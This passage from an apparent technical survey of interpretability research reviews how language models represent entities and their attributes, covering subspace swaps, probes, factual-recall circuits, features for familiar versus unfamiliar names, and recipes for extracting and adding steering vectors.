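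Absorption got worse as dictionary size increased in most of the designs that Karvonen and colleagues tested. The exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy and got only slightly worse. It was also generally the best at separating concepts at the usual level of sparsity, roughly 40 to 200 active features at a time.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

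A Golden Gate Bridge feature is useful for getting a model to talk about the bridge, but less useful for changing the city the model gives for the bridge without also changing the colour it gives. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this second kind of change.

The test works by partial patching. A researcher runs Llama2-7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and, separately, on "Tokyo is a large city", and then copies part of the hidden state at "Tokyo" into the state at "Paris". If that part holds the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. The researcher then repeats the swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French. Two scores summarise the results:

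- Cause is the share of swaps that change the chosen attribute to the other entity's value.
- Isolation (Iso) is the share of swaps that leave the other attributes as they were.

The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso. The full dataset has 3,552 cities with six attributes each, along with Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang and colleagues kept only entities and prompts that the model handles well, and tested each method on entities or prompts not seen in training.

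The most successful methods swap a subspace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a matrix W whose rows are k perpendicular directions of length 1, and replaces only the part of the state that lies along them:

h_new = (I − WᵀW) h_Paris + WᵀW h_Tokyo

With k = 4,096 this would be ordinary activation patching. Huang and colleagues tried values from 32 to 2,048. DAS trains W only to change the chosen attribute. Their own variant, multi-task DAS (MDAS), also trains it to preserve the others. These are the average scores, in percent:

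| What the method swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (main axes of variation) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| A subspace found by a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected coordinates of the hidden state | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| A subspace found by DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A subspace found by MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

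These scores are less impressive than they look, because a method that changed nothing would score close to 50%, with almost perfect isolation and almost no effect. Only the methods trained on the results of actual swaps do better than that, and some only slightly. The autoencoder in this comparison was small, with 16,384 features, and for languages it came close to changing nothing. Its swaps left a city's other attributes unchanged 92% of the time but changed the language only 5% of the time.

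With its extra training, MDAS isolates a city's country from its other attributes much better than DAS does, but it changes the country somewhat less often. On new cities, DAS changed the country in 84% of cases but left the other attributes intact in only 30%. MDAS changed the country in 66% and left the others intact in 83%.

Even MDAS couldn't separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty probably lies in the model, and it may not be a defect. If a model infers a city's language partly from its country, then changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. A test that counts only French as correct would then require an answer that the model's knowledge doesn't support.

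*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) included part of this test in a broader benchmark, with Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It used only cities, and half of the swaps should change the answer, so a method that does nothing would again score near 50%. At the best layer, DAS scored 67% for country and 70% for language in Gemma, and 64% and 70% in Llama. Features from large public autoencoders scored between 56% and 59%, no better overall than selected coordinates of the untransformed hidden state (58% to 65%). The comparison was fairer to autoencoders than the original test, so their weak result is more convincing. But the test measures whether a method can separate attributes, so an autoencoder could have an excellent feature for Paris and still fail, because that feature would carry the country and the language together.

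A later result casts doubt on the subspaces as well. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an MDAS subspace for language in Llama-3.1-8B and got only 14.3% accuracy on held-out cases. To find out where it worked, they drew a graph of cities and connected two cities if swaps between them gave the expected answers in both directions. Only about 10% of the possible pairs were connected. Most of the connections fell within two clusters, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, where about 98% of the swaps worked.

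Those successes are weak evidence of transfer, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English" and can therefore succeed without transferring anything. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS had isolated the language only by collapsing it into a few coarse groups. Their 14.3% isn't comparable with the 70% in *MIB*, where leaving the answer unchanged is correct half the time. It is consistent with one of the weakest results in *RAVEL*, where intervening on the MDAS subspace for language changed the answer in only 20% of cases on new prompts.

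### What all entities have in common

An entity representation also contains information that isn't specific to the entity, such as that the word is a proper noun. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tried to remove this shared part in order to edit facts in a model's weights, for example to make the model answer that Apple developed Chrome. Such editing methods treat an MLP layer as a lookup table. The activations of its neurons at the last token of "Chrome" form a key k, and the layer's output matrix W turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which carries the fact. If part of the key is the same for thousands of entities, an edit to Chrome will affect all of them.

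Park and colleagues collected keys for 10,000 entities, averaging each over several different preceding texts, and put them in a matrix. A singular value decomposition then gives a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the keys' total squared length they account for. They took the first m directions, U_m, as the entity-agnostic subspace and subtracted it:

k′ = k − U_m U_mᵀ k

The remainder is the entity-specific part. In Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Qwen2.5 7B, edits with this method still changed the intended fact and disturbed unrelated facts much less than edits with earlier methods. This suggests the model can recognise an entity without the shared part. The evidence is indirect, because the method also restricts the new value to two directions, which could account for some of the improvement. The procedure also doesn't quite match Park and colleagues' description of the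 entity-agnostic part as the one that varies little between entities, because the directions that account for the most squared length could include some along which entities differ a lot.

The key helps show how neurons and subspaces are related. It is a list of neuron activations, and an entity cell is the special case in which one activation accounts for most of the key's effect. The injection experiment in Qwen similarly used the mean-entity vector to supply what entities share and the neuron to supply the difference. The degree to which one neuron is enough can therefore vary between models and between entities.

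Differences in layer depth may explain the rest. In Llama2-7B, the subspaces that MDAS found for a city's country in the earliest layers didn't work on new cities. The swaps began to have a substantial effect at layer 8, and isolation rose from 0.5 there to 0.8 at layer 16, halfway through the network. We would expect this if the early layers mainly establish which city the name refers to and later layers represent its attributes in separate but overlapping subspaces. This explanation is plausible, but it combines results from different models, since the evidence for entity cells comes mostly from Qwen and the evidence for attribute subspaces from Llama and Gemma.

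### What does it prove that a location can be decoded?

Before they turned to swaps, many researchers looked for attributes with probes, but the *RAVEL* data show that probes can mislead. At layer 7 of Llama2-7B, a linear probe for the birth year of Nobel laureates was 100% accurate on new prompts about people from its training set but only 1% accurate on new people. The probe had memorised the birth year of each laureate it was trained on, and used the hidden state only to identify the person.

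Testing on new entities removes that problem, but probes may still succeed using only information about which words occur together. In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes on Llama-2 could predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures that the probes had never seen, and called such representations basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur near each other. On about 7,000 held-out places and a similar number of people, static vectors reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

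Word use contains a surprising amount of information about geography, even when the words don't mention coordinates. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while names of places further west have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue".

Averaging the vectors of the words in a name can't settle which Georgia is meant. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has one static vector for each Wikipedia article. For places and people with such a vector, the results were:

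| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

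Using entity vectors instead of averaged words closes much of the gap to the language models. A good part of what the models add therefore comes from identifying which entity a name refers to, which happens in the early layers. As Barenholtz acknowledges, the comparison favours the entity vectors in one respect, because they start with the correct identity and the models have to infer it. Matching R² values can also hide a large difference in precision, as Pythia's typical error is half that of the entity vectors.

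Barenholtz argues that the remaining advantage is mostly coarse sorting. Guessing the average location of the correct country gives an R² of at least 0.96, which is better than any of the models. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated with the true positions at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When the probe's training data left out an entire continent, every representation predicted that continent's coordinates less accurately than a constant guess, whereas a real map should do better.

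Another of Barenholtz's results gives some support to the map. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's hidden states that a linear function could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. It ordered places within countries considerably better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing whatever the static vectors could predict lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the model encodes some geography within countries that these static vectors don't capture, even if an ordinary probe mostly picks up the country. The largest model in the comparison had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may encode more.

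The criticism applies to decoding, and Barenholtz says it doesn't cover interventions. A swap that changes the continent from Europe to Asia shows that the model uses the swapped part of the hidden state to answer, whether that part encodes a position on a map or a set of associations with Asia. To tell those apart, Barenholtz suggests cases where the two differ, such as a place whose described location differs from the one its name suggests.

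## How do later layers use the entity representation to answer?

When swapping the representation at "Paris" changes the model's answer from Europe to Asia, attention must carry information from that token to the end of the prompt, where the answer is produced. The layer at which this happens and the form the information takes matter for steering, because a vector inserted at the name can't affect the answer after the last layer where attention carries information from that position.

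### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Geva and colleagues worked out what is now the standard account, using GPT-2 (the version with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers) and GPT-J. For each model they collected about 1,200 prompts that it completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and then cut connections inside the network. To stop the final position r from attending to an earlier position c, they set the corresponding entry of the attention mask in every head to minus infinity,

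M_rc = −∞

which makes the attention weight zero. They did this for nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, since information blocked at a single layer could cross at a neighbouring one.

Blocking attention to the name in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and the largest drop came from blocking at earlier layers. So the final position receives information about the relation being queried first and information about the entity later. The same order appeared in prompts that arrange the name and the relation differently, so word order alone doesn't explain it.

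By the time the final position reads from the name, the hidden state at the name's last token contains much more information than the name itself. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to this token and measured what share of the top 50 tokens, ignoring common words, occur in Wikipedia passages about the entity. The share rises through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the name's embeddings. GPT-2's list for Iron Man includes "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The lists mix facts with looser associations. The one for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

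The MLPs do most of this enrichment. Zeroing the MLP updates at the last token of the name for ten consecutive early layers cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while zeroing the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

To find out how one attribute gets from the entity representation to the output, Geva and colleagues decoded the update that each attention block writes to the final position. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one of these updates had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31% for MLP updates. When an attention update had the answer as its top token, the answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the name's own state, so the heads don't just copy whatever is most prominent there. Some heads also seem to store facts themselves. In 30% of these successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked a token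 of the name to the answer.

In one experiment, they took hidden states from early layers at the name and fed them to the attention blocks of later layers, skipping the enrichment in between. Extraction fell by up to half. An early-layer entity vector inserted late in the network should have the same problem, since it may identify the entity without containing the attribute that the heads extract.

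### Sums and linear maps

Neel Nanda and colleagues described a similar circuit in 2023. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) repeated that analysis on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It again found early attention heads that merge the name into its last token and later heads that move the entity's attributes to the final position.

In about a third of GPT-2's prompts, however, the answer was not the top-ranked token in any attention update. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) offers an explanation. On a small set of facts, it found several separate mechanisms that together produce the correct answer by adding their contributions, though none is sufficient alone. For example, one component could make everything associated with France more likely while another makes every capital more likely, and only "Paris" would be boosted by both. If recall works this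 way, swapping the entity changes only some of the terms in the sum.

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the whole route from name to answer could be replaced by one simple function per relation. If s is the hidden state at the name and o is the state from which the model predicts the answer, their approximation is

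o ≈ W s + b

They estimated W from the model by measuring how small changes in s change o on a few example prompts and averaging the results (the mean Jacobian). *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Paccanaro and Hinton in the early 2000s and counts 47 relations in this test. For most of them, the map predicted GPT-J's output better than random guessing. On company CEOs, where linear maps are known to do poorly, no method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) extended the maps to word forms in GPT-J and Llama-7b, where multiplying by W worked nearly as well as the full formula with b.

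A more recent paper, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), trained linear probes on more data per relation and tested them on entities outside the training set. It scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the score averaged 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. These results don't contradict the CEO result, because a trained probe can find an attribute that is linearly present in the state, while the Jacobian approximates what the model does with the state. The model may well extract an attribute nonlinearly even when a linear map could also extract it.

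### The relation takes control before the entity

Blocking attention shows when information crosses, but not when it begins to determine the answer. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, used patching to measure the latter in four models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2. The eight families of prompts covered capitals, official languages, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols, so "entity" here includes verbs, nouns and adjectives. Agarwal gave the eight families equal weight in the results on entities, so only a quarter of each average concerns countries.

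Two kinds of patch at the final position test separately for control of the relation and control of the entity. Both use the target prompt "The capital of France is". If the source prompt is "The official language of France is" and the answer changes from Paris to French, the patched state controls the relation. If the source is "The capital of Japan is" and the answer changes to Tokyo, the patched state controls which entity the answer is about. Agarwal patched every other layer and defined the onset of control as the first tested layer where more than 40% of patches succeed, as long as more than 40% also succeed at the next tested layer.

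| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

The relation came first in every model, at every threshold from 20% to 50%. The size of the gap is less certain than the order. At a 50% threshold, the gap shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers, mostly because relation control rises gradually while entity control rises abruptly.

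Agarwal also patched between prompts that differ in both country and question. When the final state of "The official language of Japan is" was patched into the prompt about France's capital, the most common output in the middle layers was "French", which is neither prompt's own answer. At the best layer for each model, this happened in 79–86% of cases, and the source's own answer, "Japanese", appeared in at most 11%. The middle-layer state at the final position works like a question with the entity left blank. In late layers, "Japanese" became the most common output.

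Agarwal patched the entity position instead of the final position and found that the models work out the entity before the late onset. In early and middle layers, patching the entity position transferred the source's answer 90–100% of the time, compared with about 2.4% for the final position. In late layers, the final position reached 88–97% and the entity position fell to 2–4%. The switch came at layers 18–20 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20–22 in Llama-3-8B, 32 in Qwen2.5-3B and 24–26 in Phi-2, close to the entity onsets in the table.

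When patching replaces the entity representation at the name's position, Llama-3-8B can still read the new entity from that position at a layer 60% of the way through the model. In Qwen2.5-3B, this works until nearly 90% of the way through.

Agarwal also steered by adding a direction, the difference between two states, at normal strength. Relation directions, averaged over prompts, worked in 62–77% of cases in the middle layers. Entity directions, built separately for each pair, worked in only 0.9–25.3% of cases in those layers, but in 43.0–95.2% in late layers. Random directions worked in at most 1.5% of cases. The directions appear to have been added at the final position, because replacing the state at the entity position worked very well in the middle layers.

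For most purposes, entity steering does not belong in the late layers, although the steering numbers alone could suggest that it does. Late in the network, the final position probably holds the answer "Tokyo" more than the entity Japan, and an experiment that counts "Tokyo" as success can't distinguish the two. In Agarwal's controls, late patches from completely unrelated prompts also imposed the source's answer in 92–97% of cases, which supports this reading. A late "Japan" direction taken from prompts about capitals might therefore produce "Tokyo" even when the question is about the currency, though Agarwal did not test this.

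The evidence fairly clearly supports adding an early-layer entity vector at the position of the name, or of a placeholder for one, as in the experiments with entity cells. The vector should go in early enough for the MLPs to enrich it and for later heads to read the result. At the final position, the same vector would mostly miss the processing that turns an entity into an answer. The evidence comes from short fill-in-the-blank prompts and models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the exact layers will vary, but the two positions behave so differently that the choice between them should matter well beyond these models.

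Sometimes the answer to one step is the entity for the next, as in "the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo". Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, studied such chains in a small transformer that runs the same four layers six times. The model had learned artificial facts, and the prompt gave only the starting entity and the list of relations. Intermediate entities became decodable in the order of the chain. When the researchers replaced only the part of a hidden state that a probe associated with an intermediate entity, the later entities and the final answer changed accordingly. As a control, they took the replacement from a chain that reached the same entity by a different relation, and the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. This model therefore uses a retrieved entity in the same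 way as one named in the prompt, though its vocabulary of 217 tokens makes it very different from an ordinary language model.

### When the entity is right and recall still fails

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, found that patching the entity position had no effect, while patching the position just before the answer restored recall almost completely. This at first seems to be the opposite of Agarwal's result.

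In one experiment, two copies of Pythia-410M learned pairs of invented countries and capitals in two stages. First, one copy learned 1,000 facts as plain statements ("The capital of A is B."), while the other learned the same facts in five forms, including questions, dialogue and entries such as "Capital of A: B." Then both copies learned 1,000 new facts, only as statements. Both could complete "The capital of X is" for over 99% of the new facts tested. But when prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had trained on, the copy with varied earlier training was right 97.7% of the time and the statement-only copy 0.0%. With four times as much training on the new facts, the statement-only copy still scored 0.0%.

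The statement-only copy has learned the fact but can't retrieve it through the list form. Jang and colleagues ran the failing prompt and, after the first few layers, replaced the hidden state at its final position with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. When they patched the last token of the country's name instead, accuracy stayed at 0.0% at every layer they tried, from 0 to 6.

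The two results are compatible because the patches did different things. Agarwal's patch changed which country the prompt was about. In the experiment with invented countries, X was already the correct country, but the final position didn't encode the request for its capital in a form the model could use. Replacing one correct representation of X with another can't fix that. The test at the country's name may have been even weaker, because the listed source states all come from the answer position. If those states were patched in at the name, they would have damaged the entity representation.

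The successful patches fit Agarwal's account well. A state from a prompt about a different country worked nearly as well as one from the right country (95.1% at layer 4), which means it supplied the form of the question rather than a particular answer. Even a state from "The currency of X is" recovered the capital in 94.6% of cases. The state may not yet have specified the relation, because layer 4 of 24 is slightly earlier than any of Agarwal's relation onsets. This copy of the model had also never learned any currencies it could have given instead.

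Punctuation accounted for much of the effect. Jang and colleagues took the difference between the final states of "The value of X is" and "The value of X:" and added it to the failing prompt, which raised accuracy from 0.0% to 92.1%. Facts learned in fine-tuning are probably more brittle than facts that appeared in many forms during training, and the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B got 60% on the list form without intervention. Still, the prompt's format can mislead anyone testing an entity vector. If the vector for Japan fails to produce "Tokyo" in a new prompt, the prompt may be the cause. Testers can check this by seeing whether the model answers the same prompt correctly with the word "Japan" in it.

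### Known and unknown entities

Extraction also goes wrong when the model has learned no facts about the entity. If a prompt names an unfamiliar basketball player, for example, the model can either decline to answer or produce a made-up answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones.

They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the cases in between. Using existing sparse autoencoders, they then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score for each type of entity,

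s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

with the sign reversed for features that mark unknown entities. To find features that don't depend on the type of entity, they ranked them by their lowest score across the four types. They also excluded features that often respond to random text. The best ones were in the middle layers, with scores levelling off around layer 9 of 26 in the 2B model. The top known-entity feature in that model responds to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top unknown-entity feature responds to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

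Adding the unknown-entity feature's direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost every question about unknown entities, and it also declined to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it did lead the model to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-entity direction from all the weights that could write it made refusals much rarer. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

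Ferrando and colleagues found that attribute-extracting heads in Gemma 2 2B, such as head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20, attend more to the last token of a known name than of an unknown one. Steering with the unknown-entity direction reduced these heads' attention even to known names, and steering with the known-entity direction increased it. This suggests that recognizing an entity partly controls whether the heads extract its attributes.

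The steering was very strong, however, at about twice the length of the hidden state, and later work gives good reason to doubt that it shows how the model normally decides. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, first reproduced the original effect in Gemma 2 2B, where steering from the name to the end of the prompt raised refusals, including expressions of uncertainty, from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range changed refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the extreme value that the published steering reaches raised them by 12 points. Since that is far below the 46-point rise in the reproduction, most of the published effect probably came through the tokens after the name.

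Che and Li also swapped the feature's natural values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Giving known entities the unknown value reproduced 12% of the normal difference in refusals, and the reverse swap removed 7%. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. With 148 pairs, none of these four effects is clearly different from zero.

A single feature may be too narrow a target, so they repeated the exchange with the average difference between known and unknown states:

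| Model | Difference reproduced | Difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, this direction is nearly enough to cause a refusal when present at the name, but the model barely depends on it there. This may be because other positions or layers hold the same information, which would also help explain why Ferrando and colleagues saw a large effect when they removed their direction everywhere at once.

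Other studies show the same split between detecting and controlling:

- Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separates known from unknown entities well, with an AUROC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but steering with it did not improve the model's choice of when to refuse. Removing 200 features together did change its behaviour, by raising wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77%.
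- Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, could identify invented entities perfectly in Gemma 2 2B from layer 5 onwards. The detecting direction was about 83 degrees from the direction that produces a refusal, so the two are almost unrelated, and three other models gave similar angles.
- Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3-1.7B just before its first word. Most invented answers then began like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals. The opposite push turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact.

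Some results are more favourable. Kazei cites work by Lindsey and colleagues confirming that known-entity features suppress refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, reports directions that change how models handle unknown entities with little disruption. It now seems well established that models register whether a name is familiar, but not that a single feature at the name normally determines whether they answer or refuse.

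Che and Li also compared the known-entity feature with the complete entity representation. They asked Gemma 2 2B the same questions under a common name and a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name over 500 pairs. Copying only the feature's value from the common name to the alias changed accuracy by −0.2 points, whereas copying the full hidden state at the last token of the name recovered 10.6 of the 11.2 points.

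## How is a reusable entity vector extracted?

Copying the hidden state from "Battlefield Play4Free" to "BFP4F" recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, but both prompts contained the same question. To use a hidden state in a different prompt, a researcher has to keep the part that identifies the entity and remove the part that came from the original prompt. The table lists six ways to do this. In the formulas, h(Japan, p) is the model's hidden state at a chosen layer and position for a prompt p about Japan.

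| Recipe | Formula | What it removes | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw state | v = h(Japan, p) | Nothing | The entity, the prompt and whatever all hidden states share |
| State minus a baseline | v = h(Japan, p) − average of h(w, p) over unrelated words w | Whatever the prompt contributes for any word | Everything that sets Japan apart from an average word, including that it is a country |
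| Average over contexts | v = (1/n) Σ h(Japan, pᵢ) | Details of individual contexts | The entity, its usual surroundings and whatever all hidden states share |
| Difference between two entities | v = h(Japan, p) − h(France, p) | The prompt and everything the two countries share | What is particular to Japan, minus what is particular to France |
| One vector per token | vⱼ = hⱼ(name, p) for each token j of the name | Nothing, unless combined with a subtraction | The same as the raw state, with each token's information kept separate |
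| Trained vector | v = argmax Σ log P(target, given h + v) | Nothing directly | Anything that makes the target output more likely |

Researchers often combine these, for example by averaging over contexts and then subtracting a baseline.

### A worked example

Suppose that hidden states had only three numbers. The first depends on the prompt, the second is high for countries, and the third is positive for Japan and negative for France. For the prompt "Tell me about", followed by a word, some invented values are:

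- Japan: (10, 4, 3)
- France: (10, 4, −2)
- average of unrelated words: (10, 0, 0)

The raw state for Japan is (10, 4, 3). Subtracting the baseline gives

(10, 4, 3) − (10, 0, 0) = (0, 4, 3)

and subtracting France gives

(10, 4, 3) − (10, 4, −2) = (0, 0, 5)

The prompt's 10 cancels both times. Subtracting France also cancels the 4 that the two countries have in common.

Now take a new prompt, "The currency of", which contributes −8 instead of 10. If "Japan" came next, its state would be (−8, 4, 3), so that is the result we want. Here is what happens when we add each vector at "France", where the state is (−8, 4, −2), and at a placeholder "X", where it is (−8, 0, 0):

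| Vector added | At "France" | At "X" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw state (10, 4, 3) | (2, 8, 1) | (2, 4, 3) |
| Minus the baseline (0, 4, 3) | (−8, 8, 1) | **(−8, 4, 3)** |
| Minus France (0, 0, 5) | **(−8, 4, 3)** | (−8, 0, 5) |

Adding the difference between the two countries correctly turns France into Japan, while adding the baseline-subtracted vector correctly fills an empty placeholder. Each vector gives the wrong result in the other position. For example, adding the baseline-subtracted vector at "France" makes the state twice as country-like as it should be and leaves some of France in it. Adding the raw state is wrong in both positions because it also adds information from the old prompt. Replacing the state at "France" with the raw state would give (10, 4, 3), which has the right country but the old prompt's information instead of the current prompt's.

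Baseline subtraction also lets a researcher store one vector per entity and compute the difference between any two later. For example, France's vector is (0, 4, −2), and subtracting it from Japan's gives (0, 0, 5) again.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers with no such labels, and the prompt's contribution cancels completely only if the contributions of the entity and the prompt add together. They probably don't add exactly, since Chen and colleagues found that a transferred change usually reproduces only part of a real name's effect.

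### Activation addition

Turner and colleagues turned the subtraction of two prompts into a general steering method, which they call activation addition. They pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens, run both through the model, and subtract the hidden states at a chosen layer, position by position:

h_A = h₊ − h₋

They then multiply the result by a coefficient c and add it to the hidden states of the user's prompt at the same layer, starting from the first position. For the "wedding" vector in GPT-2-XL, h₊ comes from the word "weddings" and h₋ from a blank space. In their main tests, they add it at layer 16 with c = 1.

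Since the subtraction works position by position, h_A is a sequence of vectors, one per token. It directly affects only the first few positions of the user's prompt, but every later position can attend to those, so the topic can influence everything the model writes.

Adding the vector evidently does something different from adding the word to the prompt, at least at the strength tested. Turner and colleagues compared the vector with the word "weddings" placed in front of each sentence, and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. On sentences about weddings, the vector lowered perplexity by 12.5% and the word lowered it by 11%. On unrelated sentences, the vector barely changed perplexity, while the word raised it by 13%.

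They also tried a pair closer to an entity swap, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France". A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the two sentences have identical states until the last word. These states cancel, leaving only the difference between "Rome" and "France". With this vector added at layer 24 with c = 10, GPT-2-XL continued "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to" with "the Vatican" instead of the Place de la Concorde.

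This answer is weak evidence that the vector changed where the model places the tower, because a vector that merely made the model talk about Rome could have produced it too. The completion soon moves on to a giant bell in New York and the dome of St Peter's, and Turner and colleagues chose it as the most compelling of three.

Subtracting a blank space from "Love" did not give a vector that made GPT-2-XL's output more loving, but subtracting "Hate" did. Judging by the worked example, this may be because a blank space has little in common with "Love", so subtracting it leaves in much that any word would have, while subtracting "Hate" removes most of that.

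### How much do the earliest layers contribute?

An even simpler method would use the word's embedding instead of activations from a later layer. Turner and colleagues tested this with the vector "Anger" minus "Calm". When they record this vector at layer 20 and add it there with coefficient c = 10, GPT-2-XL continues "I think you're" with insults. For the test, they still added the vector at layer 20 but computed it from the embeddings.

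With embeddings, the completions became barely angrier, if at all. With hidden states recorded just before layer 2, they became noticeably angrier, though some samples were insulting and others called the reader a very nice person. This effect was smaller than with the layer-20 vector. Turner and colleagues conclude that layers 0 and 1 do a substantial part of the processing that makes the vector effective.

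There is a problem with this conclusion, which is that hidden states grow as they move through the network. Turner and colleagues report that early-layer states have much smaller norms (lengths) than those at layer 20, with a large jump between layers 0 and 2. Each layer rescales the hidden state before reading it, so the influence of an added vector depends on its length relative to the state:

relative strength = |α| ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

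The embedding difference may have failed because it pointed in the wrong direction or because it was too short. A vector of length 10 changes a state of length 20 a lot but barely changes a state of length 400. Scaling all three vectors to the same length before adding them would distinguish the two explanations. The test also relied on reading sample completions rather than on a score.

The case for the first few layers is stronger for names, because these layers merge the pieces of the name. Scaling the embedding of the final "t" in "Mandelbrot" by any amount would not produce a representation of the mathematician.

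### Mean-centring

Finding a good opposite is easy for "Love" but hard for most entities. France is one possible contrast to Japan, but so are China, Toyota and a blank space, and each leaves something different in the vector. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, avoid the choice by subtracting an average over ordinary text. They start from the observation that hidden states are not spread evenly around zero but are all shifted in roughly the same direction. They write each state in a set of texts on one theme as

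xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

where f is the direction for the theme, b is the shift common to all hidden states, and vᵢ is everything else about that particular text. Averaging over many texts makes the vᵢ terms cancel if they are independent and centred on zero, and leaves αf + b. The average over a broad sample of training text is approximately b, so

f ≈ μ_target − μ_training

up to its length.

The shift can completely hide the theme. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2-XL's states at layer 29 over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and used the logit lens to list the top five tokens for each average. All three lists contained "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

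Centring also helped with steering. In GPT-J, Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the states from examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to the states for a prompt with no examples. At layer 15, centring raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, with most of the gain coming from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French. These vectors represent a relation rather than an entity, but an uncentred entity vector contains the same shift. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the shift didn't predict which layers would benefit.

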